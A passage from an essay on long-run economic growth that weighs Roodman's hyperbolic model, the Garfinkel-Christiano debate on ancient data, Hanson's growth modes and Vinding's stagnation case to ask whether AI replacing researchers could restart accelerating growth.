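The last row shows why Roodman's date is so early. For 2019's output, his fitted equation predicts growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was about 3%. His model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for how fast it has grown recently, so its projection starts from the higher rate. The same curve starting from 3% would reach infinity around 2080.

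So in this model, slower growth delays the explosion. A world growing at 2% reaches it 30 years later than one growing at 3%. Roodman's own estimates also slipped as he included more recent data. When he used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, which was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away.

In the equation, growth depends on the current size of the economy, and slow decades leave the economy smaller than it would have been. Nothing builds up during a slow period that would later speed up growth, so the slowdown since 1960 does not make an acceleration overdue. The old trend would need a reason to resume, and the only reason in this argument is the fourth step, that AI can replace the missing people.

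### Whether a shortage of people slowed growth

Before turning to AI, it's worth checking whether the loop broke when the argument says it did, and whether that is why growth slowed.

1960 is too early a date for world population to have left von Foerster's curve. Alexander wrote that it did so in 1961, but the population growth rate kept rising until 1968, when it peaked at 2.1% a year. Umpleby, who followed the prediction for decades, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. Willms finds that population was still ahead in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000. Population had been growing more slowly than the curve required since the mid-1970s, but it was far enough ahead by then that the curve took about 20 years to catch up. For 2019, the formula gives about 24 billion people, but the actual number was 7.6 billion.

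In the richest countries the change came much earlier. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7% a year. If growth at the frontier depended on the number of Americans, it should have slowed long before 1960. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is the whole world's, but this creates a problem with the dates.

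The fall in births after 1968 can't have caused the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, because a fall in births takes decades to affect research. Someone who would have been born in 1970 would have begun a research career in the mid-1990s at the earliest. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s, when the fall in births could first have reduced the number of new researchers.

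There was no shortage of researchers either. Bloom and his co-authors found that the effective number of researchers in the United States rose about 23-fold after the 1930s, or around 4% a year, nearly twice as fast as world population has ever grown. American families had fewer children, but the country put a much larger share of its people and money into research.

The second and third steps therefore need a weaker form. The old loop supplied extra researchers at a rate that rose as the economy grew. Sending more people to university can also raise the number of researchers quickly, but only for a time, because a country can't put more than 100% of its workers into research. So the broken loop may well explain why growth stopped speeding up, but it doesn't explain why growth then fell, which must have another cause, such as ideas getting harder to find or firms getting less out of them.

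This weaker form is enough for the rest of the argument. If growth used to accelerate because more output led to more minds, and stopped accelerating because it no longer did, then a technology that restores this link might restart the acceleration. But the weaker form makes the argument depend less on stagnation. On this argument, AI would restore the missing acceleration, and the link from output to minds could have been just as broken if growth had held steady at its fast postwar rate.

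### Whether AI can turn money into researchers

It takes some 25 years to raise and train a human researcher, and spending more can't shorten that by much. AI Impacts points out that an economy driven by population could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, and that this limit might not apply if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as it has chips for.

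But this only turns money into researchers if the AI can replace a researcher. If it only helps, by doing 80% of a scientist's work almost instantly and for free, the scientist can get through five times as much. That would be a huge gain, but it would happen only once. Doubling the spending on AI would add nothing more, because the remaining 20% still needs a person and the number of people hasn't changed. To get from five times to ten times, the AI would have to take over half of the remaining work.

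If AI can do all of the work, twice the money buys twice the research, and the discoveries pay for more AI. This is the earlier feedback loop between population and ideas, with computer chips taking the place of additional people. If AI can do only some of the work, growth could speed up for as long as AI kept taking over more of it, but would level off if some part stayed with people.

AI in 2026 looks more like a very capable assistant than a replacement for people. It does a large and growing share of the work in some fields, especially software, but people still mostly choose the problems and judge the results. That can change quickly, and the evidence on automated research needs closer examination than it gets here. The argument depends on whether the last tasks left to people are few and easy to hand over to AI, or a lasting bottleneck.

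Replacing human researchers with AI may not be enough to restart the acceleration. Many experiments also need laboratories, materials, patients or time. And if research productivity keeps falling, the number of AI researchers has to grow quickly just to keep progress at the same pace. Roodman notes that this doesn't rule out acceleration, because output can grow fast enough to pay for the extra research. Nobody has good estimates of the numbers that determine whether this would happen with AI.

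The long-run growth curve describes how growth accelerated while higher output still led to larger populations. It contains no information about chips or software, so it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as a forecast of when advanced AI will be able to do any of this. At most, the curve gives an idea of what might follow.

### How sharp the break would be

Even then, returning to the historical curve would not produce a sharp break. An economy growing at 3% would be growing at 3.6% after ten years and 5.9% after thirty. The growth rate would have to reach about 12% before it could triple within a decade, so several decades of gradual acceleration would come first.

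For a sudden break, the loop with AI in it would have to run faster than the loop with people in it. There are two decent reasons to think it could. First, copying software is far quicker than raising children. Second, the world has become rich without turning its wealth into more people, as the old loop would have done. At Roodman's subsistence figure of $400 a year per person, the output of 2019 would support about 184 billion people, or 24 times as many as were alive. People are unlikely to spend everything above subsistence on AI, but if AI can do research, part of that wealth could pay for a vast number of new researchers within a few years.

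This is the closest thing in the argument to built-up pressure, but it comes from wealth rather than slow growth, and faster productivity growth would have produced more of it.

Slow growth goes with a larger reserve of unspent wealth only when compared with a world where birth rates never fell. According to the argument, that world would have grown faster but had more people and less income per person, leaving less for AI to convert. The fall in births would then be a cause of both the slowdown and a sharper break later. But this link depends on the third step, and the dates suggest that the fall in births had little to do with the slowdown people call stagnation.

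## What the records of long-run growth can and cannot show

Everyone in this debate accepts that growth sped up after about 1700, but they disagree about the thousands of years before that. If growth was already speeding up, the Industrial Revolution continued an old pattern, which AI might restart. If growth was slow and roughly steady, the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, and the feedback loop between people and ideas loses most of its historical support.

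### Where the old figures come from

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century, and most countries held their first one in the nineteenth or later. For earlier dates, economists mostly rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. It gives populations for the world's countries at intervals of 50 or 100 years, often back to AD 1 or earlier.

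In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at these numbers. For Burma, the only evidence they mention is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their figures go back to 400 BC. Where they had no evidence, they often picked a round growth rate, copied the rate of a similar country, or guessed how many people the local economy could feed. They gave 35% of countries the same percentage population growth between AD 1 and AD 1000. They were open about their methods and acknowledged that they had occasionally made figures up.

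Some of these guesses rely on the pattern that later researchers look for. McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted a smooth exponential curve. Anyone who finds steady exponential growth in their data for those centuries may therefore be seeing the result of that assumption. They also sometimes inferred a country's population from how advanced they thought its economy was, so those estimates aren't independent evidence of how advanced it was.

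Other estimates of world population rarely differ from these by more than 30%, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures for decades. HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling, gives uncertainty ranges of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

Estimates of output also require a guess about average income. The economist Angus Maddison spent much of his career making such estimates, and his world figures start in AD 1. For population before 1500 he relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones, changing only 23% of their figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. The Maddison Project, which continues his work, has added newer research on living standards in western Europe but has not produced new world totals.

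The economist Brad DeLong extended the output figures back to one million BC. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to the whole of prehistory. His income figures therefore rise whenever his population figures grow faster, which makes output accelerate more than population. Between AD 1 and AD 1000, DeLong's method has average income rising from $404 to $494, but Maddison's figures show it falling from $467 to $453.

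DeLong also published a version of his figures that multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejects this adjustment because goods improved before 1800 too, and nobody knows by how much. Christiano's list of doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's figures without it.

Roodman needed similar shortcuts for his own series. He starts from a subsistence income in 10,000 BC. For later dates before 1500 where he has no figure, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. Average income in his series therefore dips between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, although historians think the survivors became richer.

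To see how much such errors matter, Roodman reran his model with all the old figures lowered, then with all of them raised. He changed the earliest figures by a factor of 2.7 and the recent ones hardly at all. His estimate of B, which measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy, stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. So the evidence that growth is much faster now than in 10,000 BC holds even if the old figures are very wrong. But he moved all the old figures in the same direction, which barely tests the timing of the acceleration. If only the figure for AD 1 is too low, growth looks too slow before that date and too fast after it, so that one error creates a false acceleration.

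### Whether growth was speeding up before 1700

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the best-known attack on the long acceleration. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also tested whether the figures show an acceleration if we take them at face value, by fitting the equation

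population growth rate = a × P^b

where P is population and a is a constant. The exponent b works like Roodman's B, so zero means exponential growth and anything higher means hyperbolic growth. Kremer had found a value of about 1.

Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that b was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. When population grows a hundredfold, a b of 0.5 makes the growth rate ten times higher, while a b of −0.2 cuts it by more than half. The range is wide enough to include steady exponential growth (b = 0). Giving more weight to longer intervals produces a clear acceleration, but this comes mostly from one data point, for 10,000 to 5,000 BC. When he dropped that point, the acceleration again became undetectable until about the time of the Industrial Revolution.

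Garfinkel deliberately left out the later data. If population didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew by exactly 2% a year, fitting the equation to the whole period would give an estimate of b well above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. A good fit to all of history therefore doesn't show whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped once.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether b is 1. Any value above zero is enough for growth to explode eventually, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero is the more important question. But his range for b includes zero, so the data up to 1700 don't show that b is above zero. They also don't rule out an acceleration nearly as strong as the one Roodman estimates.

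Roodman also objected to the method. Any curve fits any data if we can put every mismatch down to chance, so a fair comparison has to specify how large a mismatch chance could plausibly produce. His own model does this, but when he fitted it to output from 10,000 BC to 1700, it gave a probability of only about 10% to a result as extreme as the output of 1820.

A one-in-ten surprise is weak evidence by itself. The surprises come in runs, which is stronger evidence because random shocks should be scattered. When the model is fitted to all the data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is higher and higher within the range the model predicts for each date, and from 1960 it is lower and lower. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

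Christiano, who had commented on an earlier draft, defended the long acceleration with a simpler calculation. Suppose growth was fivefold between AD 0 and 1700. At the same rate, growth over the 10,000 years before AD 0 would have been roughly 13,000-fold. If about 200 million people were alive at AD 0, world population in 10,000 BC would have been about 15,000. The usual estimate is 4 million, a difference too large for any reasonable error to explain, so growth must have been much slower before AD 0 than after it.

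However, as Christiano pointed out, this conclusion depends on the figure for AD 0. If the true figure was higher, so that growth by 1500 was only twofold, the same projection gives about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. The starting population would then be about 2 million, which is within the error range for 10,000 BC. So the calculation rules out growth at the faster rate throughout, but not steady growth at a slower one. McEvedy and Jones also chose the AD 0 figure with a curve in mind.

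Archaeology offers some evidence independent of the *Atlas*. Researchers count the bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains from each period and use the total as a rough gauge of population. In many regions the counts rise in a short burst and then level off or fall, and researchers often link the burst to intensive farming. Garfinkel takes this as a hint that growth came in jumps, though he gives about a one-in-three chance that it is worthless for settling the question. Christiano trusts it less. People who change how they live also change what they leave behind, and a smooth process with many random shocks can also produce bursts.

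Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change mainly because most economic historians do. Until the nineteenth century, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and coal removed that limit on the energy supply. He also points out that the breakthrough happened in Britain. China had about 30 times as many people and comparable technology but made hardly any technological progress in the same period. If more people produce more inventions, the breakthrough would have been more likely in China.

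Christiano answers that a few centuries hardly matter on this timescale. The random shocks in Roodman's model can shift an industrial revolution by 500 years or more, so Christiano can treat Britain's lead over China as luck. This position is consistent but makes the theory hard to test, because if 500 years is within the margin of error, very little that happened between the Roman Empire and the steam engine could count against it.

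Even the reliable part of the acceleration may owe less to ideas than the theory requires. Potatoes and maize from the Americas fed much of the population growth in Europe and China after 1500, but this was a one-time gain. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 while its population grew rapidly.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano had provisionally accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show an acceleration, and Garfinkel had described smooth acceleration and a single jump as at least comparably plausible. Christiano still favoured smooth acceleration, mostly for two respectable reasons that don't come from the ancient record: it is the simpler theory, and growth clearly accelerated over the centuries with better data.

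### A graph that depends on its starting date

Scott Alexander's essay on the broken feedback loop, *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), relies on a graph of how long the world economy took to double at different dates. As in Christiano's list, the doubling time stops falling after about 1960, apparently just before growth would have become explosive.

The horizontal axis counts years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Alexander admitted that 2020 was an arbitrary choice. A reader objected that the graph looks quite different if we count back from another year, such as 2100.

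If the graph's logarithmic time scale counts back from 2020, 1960 is 60 years away and 2010 is ten years away, a ratio of six. The period from 10,000 BC to about AD 20 has the same ratio, so the 50 years from 1960 to 2010 take up as much of the graph as those first 10,000 years. If the scale counts back from 2100 instead, the 50 years take up only about a quarter as much width as the 10,000, and the recent slowdown looks much less dramatic.

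Counting back from 2020 also makes the theory look better supported than it is. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time is proportional to the time left until the formula reaches infinity, so the points form a straight line only if we count back from the date when it does. Choosing 2020 means assuming that the explosion was due at about that time.

Christiano drew a version with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which needs no starting date. Steady growth would be a flat line and hyperbolic growth a falling one, and the line still falls over most of history. The objection therefore makes Alexander's graph less dramatic but doesn't show that growth never accelerated. But Christiano's version still depends on the old output figures, and an error in one of them moves a point both horizontally and vertically. The same reader asked why Alexander had left out several periods, including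 those when the economy shrank. A shrinking economy has no doubling time to plot, so the real path was rougher than either graph suggests.

### Growth in separate eras

The main alternative to smooth acceleration is Hanson's theory of growth modes. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated output with a few exponential curves. In the simpler version he adds them together:

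output = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + …

Each term has its own size A and constant growth rate g, and t is time. A sector that grows quickly from a tiny base barely affects the total for a long time and then dominates it. For example, a sector that makes up a thousandth of a stagnant economy and doubles every 20 years needs 200 years to match the rest. After that, the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate, although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

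Hanson identified three eras, which he called hunting, farming and industry. World output grew a few hundredfold in each, at about a hundred times the rate of the era before. He calculated that if another era follows the same pattern, it could arrive within the next century, with output doubling in about two weeks or less.

This is a bold extrapolation from two transitions between three eras, or three transitions if we use the version of Hanson's model with a fourth curve. That is too few to tell whether the speed-up at each transition follows a rule. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early summary of the work, gives a doubling time of about 15 years for today's economy. A tenfold speed-up would cut that to 18 months, and a hundredfold one to eight weeks. In that summary, Hanson expected the next era's doubling time to be between one month and four years. By the end of 2000 his forecast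 was two weeks or less, which is outside the earlier range, though there was almost no new history to draw on.

The figures for the first era are also the weakest in the record. According to Roodman, Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people for the period from one million to 500,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that its own assumptions give 9.65 million. Hanson's figure of 20,000 people in two million BC comes from genetic evidence, which covers the ancestors of people alive today, not everyone alive then.

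Roodman's more basic objection is that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that farming and industry already existed on a tiny scale two million years ago and have grown at fixed rates ever since. The model has no mechanism by which one era produces the next, so we can't use it to predict whether AI, or anything else, would start a new one.

A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most of its readers would be dead before anyone could check it. The commenter was more impressed by another of Hanson's papers, which estimates that machine intelligence would make the economy grow by 45% a year. The economy would then double about every 18 months, which is far slower than every two weeks but still explosive. This estimate has the advantage of depending on assumptions about machines, which people can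 examine, rather than on a pattern in prehistory.

A third way to describe the record is that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, which would explain away much of the 1970s slowdown. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity grows this way, with changes in the size of the yearly gain in the distant past. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared this theory with steady percentage growth across countries and periods. Their method favoured constant amounts even when they gave that theory a low initial probability. If productivity does grow this way, slow percentage growth is normal long after the last change in the yearly gain, and does not indicate that another change is near.

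### What each picture implies for stagnation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he says he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker but would survive if the long acceleration in growth turned out to be an illusion. Most standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can do all the work, regardless of how growth behaved in early history. A history of sudden jumps is also a reason not to assume that growth will stay near its present rate.

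That seems right as an argument that a break is possible, but the claim about stagnation also requires that slow growth make a break more likely.

If growth accelerated smoothly, history supports the idea that AI could repair the old feedback loop. But on a smooth curve, slower growth means the explosion is further away, and growth would return to the curve gradually.

If growth came in jumps, there was no long acceleration to interrupt, and the slow decades are part of the industrial era. The chance of another jump then depends on whether we measure the time between jumps in years or in doublings of output. If there have been two jumps since 10,000 BC, farming and industry, that suggests about a 2% chance in any one century. Christiano prefers to use doublings, because more happens in a century when the economy is growing fast. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled between 15 and 16 times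 since 10,000 BC, or about eight times per jump. A century of 3% growth contains just over four doublings, which gives a much higher chance.

| World growth over the next century | Chance of a jump, counting years | Chance of a jump, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% | 42% |
| 1.5% a year | 2% | 24% |

Two jumps are far too few to support any of these numbers, but comparing the rows is still useful. Slow growth either leaves the chance of a jump unchanged or reduces it, because a slower economy goes through fewer doublings.

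If we can't tell from the data which picture is right, that leaves what Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* calls an ignorance perspective. On this view, growth has become much faster over history and nobody fully understands why, so explosive growth deserves some probability. This is the most defensible reading of the ancient record, but it doesn't support the claim that stagnation makes a break in growth more likely. What happened before 1800 doesn't depend on whether productivity slowed in the 1970s, so anything we learn from it applies equally whether growth today is slow or fast.

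## Whether slow decades count for or against a later acceleration

The years since 1960 are the best-measured period of economic history, and the world's growth rate has fallen by almost half over that time. The simplest conclusion is that growth will probably keep slowing. This challenges the view that AI will restart an interrupted acceleration, because slow decades that suggest an interruption could equally suggest that the acceleration won't resume.

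### The case that growth has already peaked

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes the fullest case for this view in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* and several related essays. The commenter who told Christiano that three doublings since 1965 had brought slower growth was quoting him. The contrast is greater from 1955, when world output was about $5.4 trillion in 1990 dollars and growing by just under 6% a year. Output has since doubled about four times, to roughly $87 trillion, but now grows only about half as fast. Vinding argues that all earlier periods of four doublings brought a clear rise in the underlying growth rate.

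He adds that growth must peak at some point, because growth of several percent a year can't last forever in a finite universe, and that the years from 1960 to 1980 are a candidate for the peak. He thinks there is a real chance that the peak is behind us, but he allows that the decline could be a dip before a much faster era.

The comparison overstates how much of the slowdown is due to technology. World population growth has fallen by more than a percentage point since its peak in 1968, which accounts for more than a third of the fall in output growth. The postwar figures also include a one-time boost from Europe and Japan rebuilding and catching up with the United States. But people who believe in the old feedback loop can't dismiss the population part so easily, because on their theory slower population growth is a reason to expect slower progress.

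Vinding also looks at computers, since they are the usual reason to expect faster growth. The speed of the world's 500th-fastest supercomputer grew at a steady exponential rate from the early 1990s until 2010, then more slowly. By the time he wrote, the 500 fastest machines combined had less power than the old trend predicted for the fastest one alone. He also thought the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs had stopped in 2018 and had been too expensive to last, given that the AI company DeepMind lost more than a billion dollars in three years.

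That last point has since proved wrong. Training runs have grown much larger because companies were willing to spend far more on them.

His argument about machines that improve machines is harder to answer. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that engineers at the chipmaker Intel design new chips on computers that run on its existing ones, so better chips help them design even better ones. Naam observed that this loop has never led to runaway improvement, and that large technology companies tend to grow more slowly in percentage terms as they get bigger. Growth also slowed during the decades when computers were already far better than people at some research tasks.

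The natural reply is that people limit the speed of any loop they are part of. As with the scientist whose AI does 80% of the work, the gain is limited until machines can do the rest. This is a fair reply, but it also suggests that if decades of partial automation did not visibly raise growth, further partial automation may not either. The case for a break would then depend almost entirely on what happens when machines take over the last tasks.

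### Sixty years or three doublings

The slow period since 1960 is long enough to matter if the record is counted in doublings of output rather than years. About three of the 15 or 16 doublings since 10,000 BC came after 1960, which is about a fifth of the total, although the period covers only about half a percent of the time.

How much we learn from not having seen an acceleration depends on whether we measure the rate of accelerations per year or per doubling, as a participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* explained. At a rate of two accelerations in 12,000 years, the chance of one in any given 66 years is about 1%, so not seeing one tells us almost nothing. If the rate is per doubling, three doublings without an acceleration tell us much more.

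Christiano, who counts in doublings, named the "great stagnation" as one of the two main pieces of numerical evidence against continuous acceleration. The other was the slow growth shown in figures for AD 1 to 1500, which are now in doubt. He also agreed that decades of stagnation should make us think further stagnation more likely. Based on the historical record, his view of a coming acceleration is "maybe, maybe not", which is still far from assuming that the future will be like the recent past.

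Roodman, whose own equation points to explosive growth, gave significant weight to the possibility that the accelerations are entirely in the past. Researchers at AI Impacts found it unclear whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

### A worked example

Slow decades can count against acceleration in general but in favour of a sudden one. A small calculation with purely illustrative starting numbers shows how.

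Imagine someone in 1960 who considers three hypotheses:

- **Acceleration continues.** Each time output doubles, there is a one-half chance that growth becomes clearly faster.
- **Acceleration is over.** Growth never speeds up again, whatever AI can do.
- **Acceleration is interrupted.** Growth doesn't speed up until AI replaces human researchers, and then it speeds up sharply.

She gives each hypothesis a weight of one-third. To update, she multiplies each weight by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

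She first needs to count the doublings. Christiano's list has one ending in 1975 and another in 1995. World output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy. That makes three, plus roughly another half for the years this count leaves out. The probability of seeing no acceleration over three doublings was ½ × ½ × ½, or one-eighth, under the "continues" hypothesis and 1 under the other two.

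| Hypothesis | Weight in 1960 | Probability of no acceleration in three doublings | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 33% | 1/8 | 6% |
| Over | 33% | 1 | 47% |
| Interrupted | 33% | 1 | 47% |

Suppose that AI does replace human researchers. Growth then eventually speeds up if acceleration continues or was interrupted, and the slow decades have lowered the chance of this from 67% to 53%. A sharp restart happens only if acceleration was interrupted, and the slow decades have raised the chance of that from 33% to 47%. Vinding's side and the other side can therefore both be right about whether the slow decades count for or against a later acceleration, because they are asking about different events.

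The rise comes entirely from nearly ruling out the "continues" hypothesis. The slow decades don't help distinguish "interrupted" from "over", since they were equally likely under both. Someone who had already ruled out a continuing acceleration would therefore learn nothing from the last 60 years about the chance of a sharp restart.

The results also depend on how plausible the "interrupted" hypothesis was to begin with, and on whether AI will replace researchers. In the table below, the lower starting weight for "interrupted" is 10%, with 45% for each of the other hypotheses. Each cell gives the chance before and after taking the slow decades into account.

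| Starting weight on "interrupted" | Chance that AI replaces researchers | Any acceleration | Sharp restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100% | 67% → 53% | 33% → 47% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% → 29% | 17% → 24% |
| 10% | 100% | 55% → 26% | 10% → 16% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% → 18% | 5% → 8% |

The direction is the same in every row, but in the last one a sharp restart remains unlikely. One good reason to prefer a low starting weight is that people developed this version of the hypothesis after seeing the slowdown and designed it to fit the slow decades. But the hypothesis doesn't rest on the growth figures alone. Birth rates also fell, and a machine that can do research would remove one of the limits on the number of researchers.

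The one-half chance per doubling is also a guess. In Christiano's list, six of the seven doublings after the first, up to 1975, were faster than the one before, which suggests a higher chance. Counting only farming and industry as accelerations gives about two in 16 doublings, or one-eighth. With that figure, "continues" still has a weight of 25%, and the chance of a sharp restart rises only from 33% to about 37%. If growth was still speeding up until 1975, as the list implies, only about two and a half doublings have passed without an acceleration. With the original one-half chance, "continues" then has a weight of 8% instead of 6%.

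A bigger problem is that the evidence in this example is the lack of acceleration, not the slow growth. If the world economy had grown by a steady 5% a year since 1960, it would have doubled more than four and a half times without accelerating, and "interrupted" would now have a weight of 49%, slightly more than the 47% it gets from the real slowdown.

The example supports the claim about stagnation only if the alternative is a world where growth kept accelerating. Compared with a world of fast, steady growth, stagnation makes no real difference to the chance of a sharp restart. Slowness itself would matter only if falling growth were more likely when acceleration has been interrupted than when it is over, and it's hard to see why it would be, since fewer births and harder-to-find ideas fit both cases.

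### What forecasters expect from AI

Most professional forecasters expect slow growth to continue. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, gives the typical baseline from government agencies and private forecasters as American growth of 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. For other countries, Vinding cites a review of long-range projections of income per person, which concluded that growth would most likely keep declining in most of them.

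The paper reports the newest large survey on the subject, which ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific, a blog that reposted the researchers' summary. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year. That is above the official baselines, but only by half a percentage point in the medium run.

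The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progress were rapid. In this extreme scenario, by 2030 AI systems invent game-changing technologies on their own, outperform all software engineers and match highly competent chief executives, and robots can do every task in a factory. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that this scenario would be the closest match to reality in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

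The table shows the median forecasts for this scenario. The output growth figures come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The total factor productivity figures and the 2025 baselines come from Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

| Forecast for the rapid scenario | 2025 baseline | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, economists | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Output growth, AI experts | 2.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
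| Total factor productivity growth, economists | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |

These numbers are strikingly low for such a world. The scenario comes close to the condition in the worked example, since AI that invents major technologies on its own has replaced researchers in at least part of their work. Yet the median economist expects growth in 2050 to be about one and a half times its 2025 rate, and the AI experts expect a little over twice that rate. Neither is a sharp break, and the economists' figure is below the roughly 4% a year that the United States averaged during its postwar boom.

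This is partly because people work less in this scenario. The economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, which offsets some of the gain in productivity. But productivity growth of 2.5% is still far below what the feedback loop between AI and ideas would produce. Most of the economists seem to think either that the loop would be weak or that something else would hold growth back. We can't tell from the medians how much of this pessimism comes from the slow decades and how much from theories about bottlenecks.

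A median also does not reflect small chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance to growth of 3% a year for the next 25 years and a 5% chance to growth of 30%. Her median forecast is that output will roughly double, but her average forecast is that it will grow 37-fold, because in the unlikely case it grows about 700-fold. Roodman made a stronger version of this point in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, arguing that giving his model even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite.

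This is a good reason for planners to look beyond the median, but it doesn't make explosive growth more likely. Vinding warns against confusing how much attention a scenario deserves, given what is at stake, with how probable it is.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters who extrapolated recent growth have made large mistakes. Vinding points out that if the growth rate of the 1960s had continued, world output would now be more than twice its actual size. Anyone who expected the growth rate to keep rising, as it had for much of the previous two centuries, would have overestimated output by even more.

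The lesson people draw from this depends on which mistake they most want to avoid. In the 1960s, the mistake was to assume that an unusually fast period would last, and today it could be to assume that an unusually slow one will. But cautious forecasts have done better than bold ones for 60 years. That record is some evidence for caution, but little evidence against the "interrupted" hypothesis, which also predicted no acceleration in those years.

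Christiano's forecast is more open-ended. He expects the world economy to be doubling every few years within "a few doublings", or roughly 20 to 80 years. If the acceleration he expects began in 2025, growth would have to average about 7% a year over the following decade. The growth figures show no sign of that yet, but a slow decade would rule out only the earliest of his possible starting dates.

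### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets offer a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. The relevant price is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so the expectation of fast growth should push real rates up. A standard textbook model puts it this way:

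real interest rate ≈ impatience + (a constant × expected growth in consumption per person)

Impatience here is the extra return people want for waiting. The constant measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and economists often set it at 1 or a little higher. With a value of 1, investors who were sure that consumption per person would grow by 30% a year would demand a real return of more than 30%. Long-term real rates in rich countries are far below that, so investors are not confident that explosive growth is coming soon.

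Low interest rates are much weaker evidence against a small chance of acceleration. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that everyone will be so rich in ten years that an extra $100 would hardly matter to them. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is then worth about 10% less to them, because there is a one in ten chance that the payment will be nearly worthless. The lower price raises the bond's yearly return by only about one percentage point, which is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

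Interest rates aren't independent of the slow decades either. In the same formula, lower expected growth means lower real rates, and investors who have seen weak growth for most of their careers may assume it will continue. If so, someone who treats both low interest rates and slow growth as evidence against a break is partly counting the same thing twice.

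## How falling research productivity affects growth driven by AI

If ideas keep getting harder to find, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. AI could supply the extra researchers, so some people who accept this explanation of the slowdown expect AI to end it dramatically. But ideas that are harder for people to find should be harder for AI to find too. The net effect on growth depends on a few numbers, some of which economists have roughly estimated.

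### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

Economists describe the link between research and technology with an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = k × S^λ × A^−β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research team produces half as much growth once technology has doubled.

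Suppose research effort grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g. More effort pushes the growth rate up by λ × n a year, and harder ideas pull it down by β × g. Growth is steady when these cancel out:

λ × n = β × g, so g = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take a value of about 0.32 for the American economy from the data of Bloom et al., so doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only 25%. If effort grows by 4% a year, roughly the American average since the 1930s, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. If effort grew by only 1% a year, technology growth would eventually fall to 0.3% a year.

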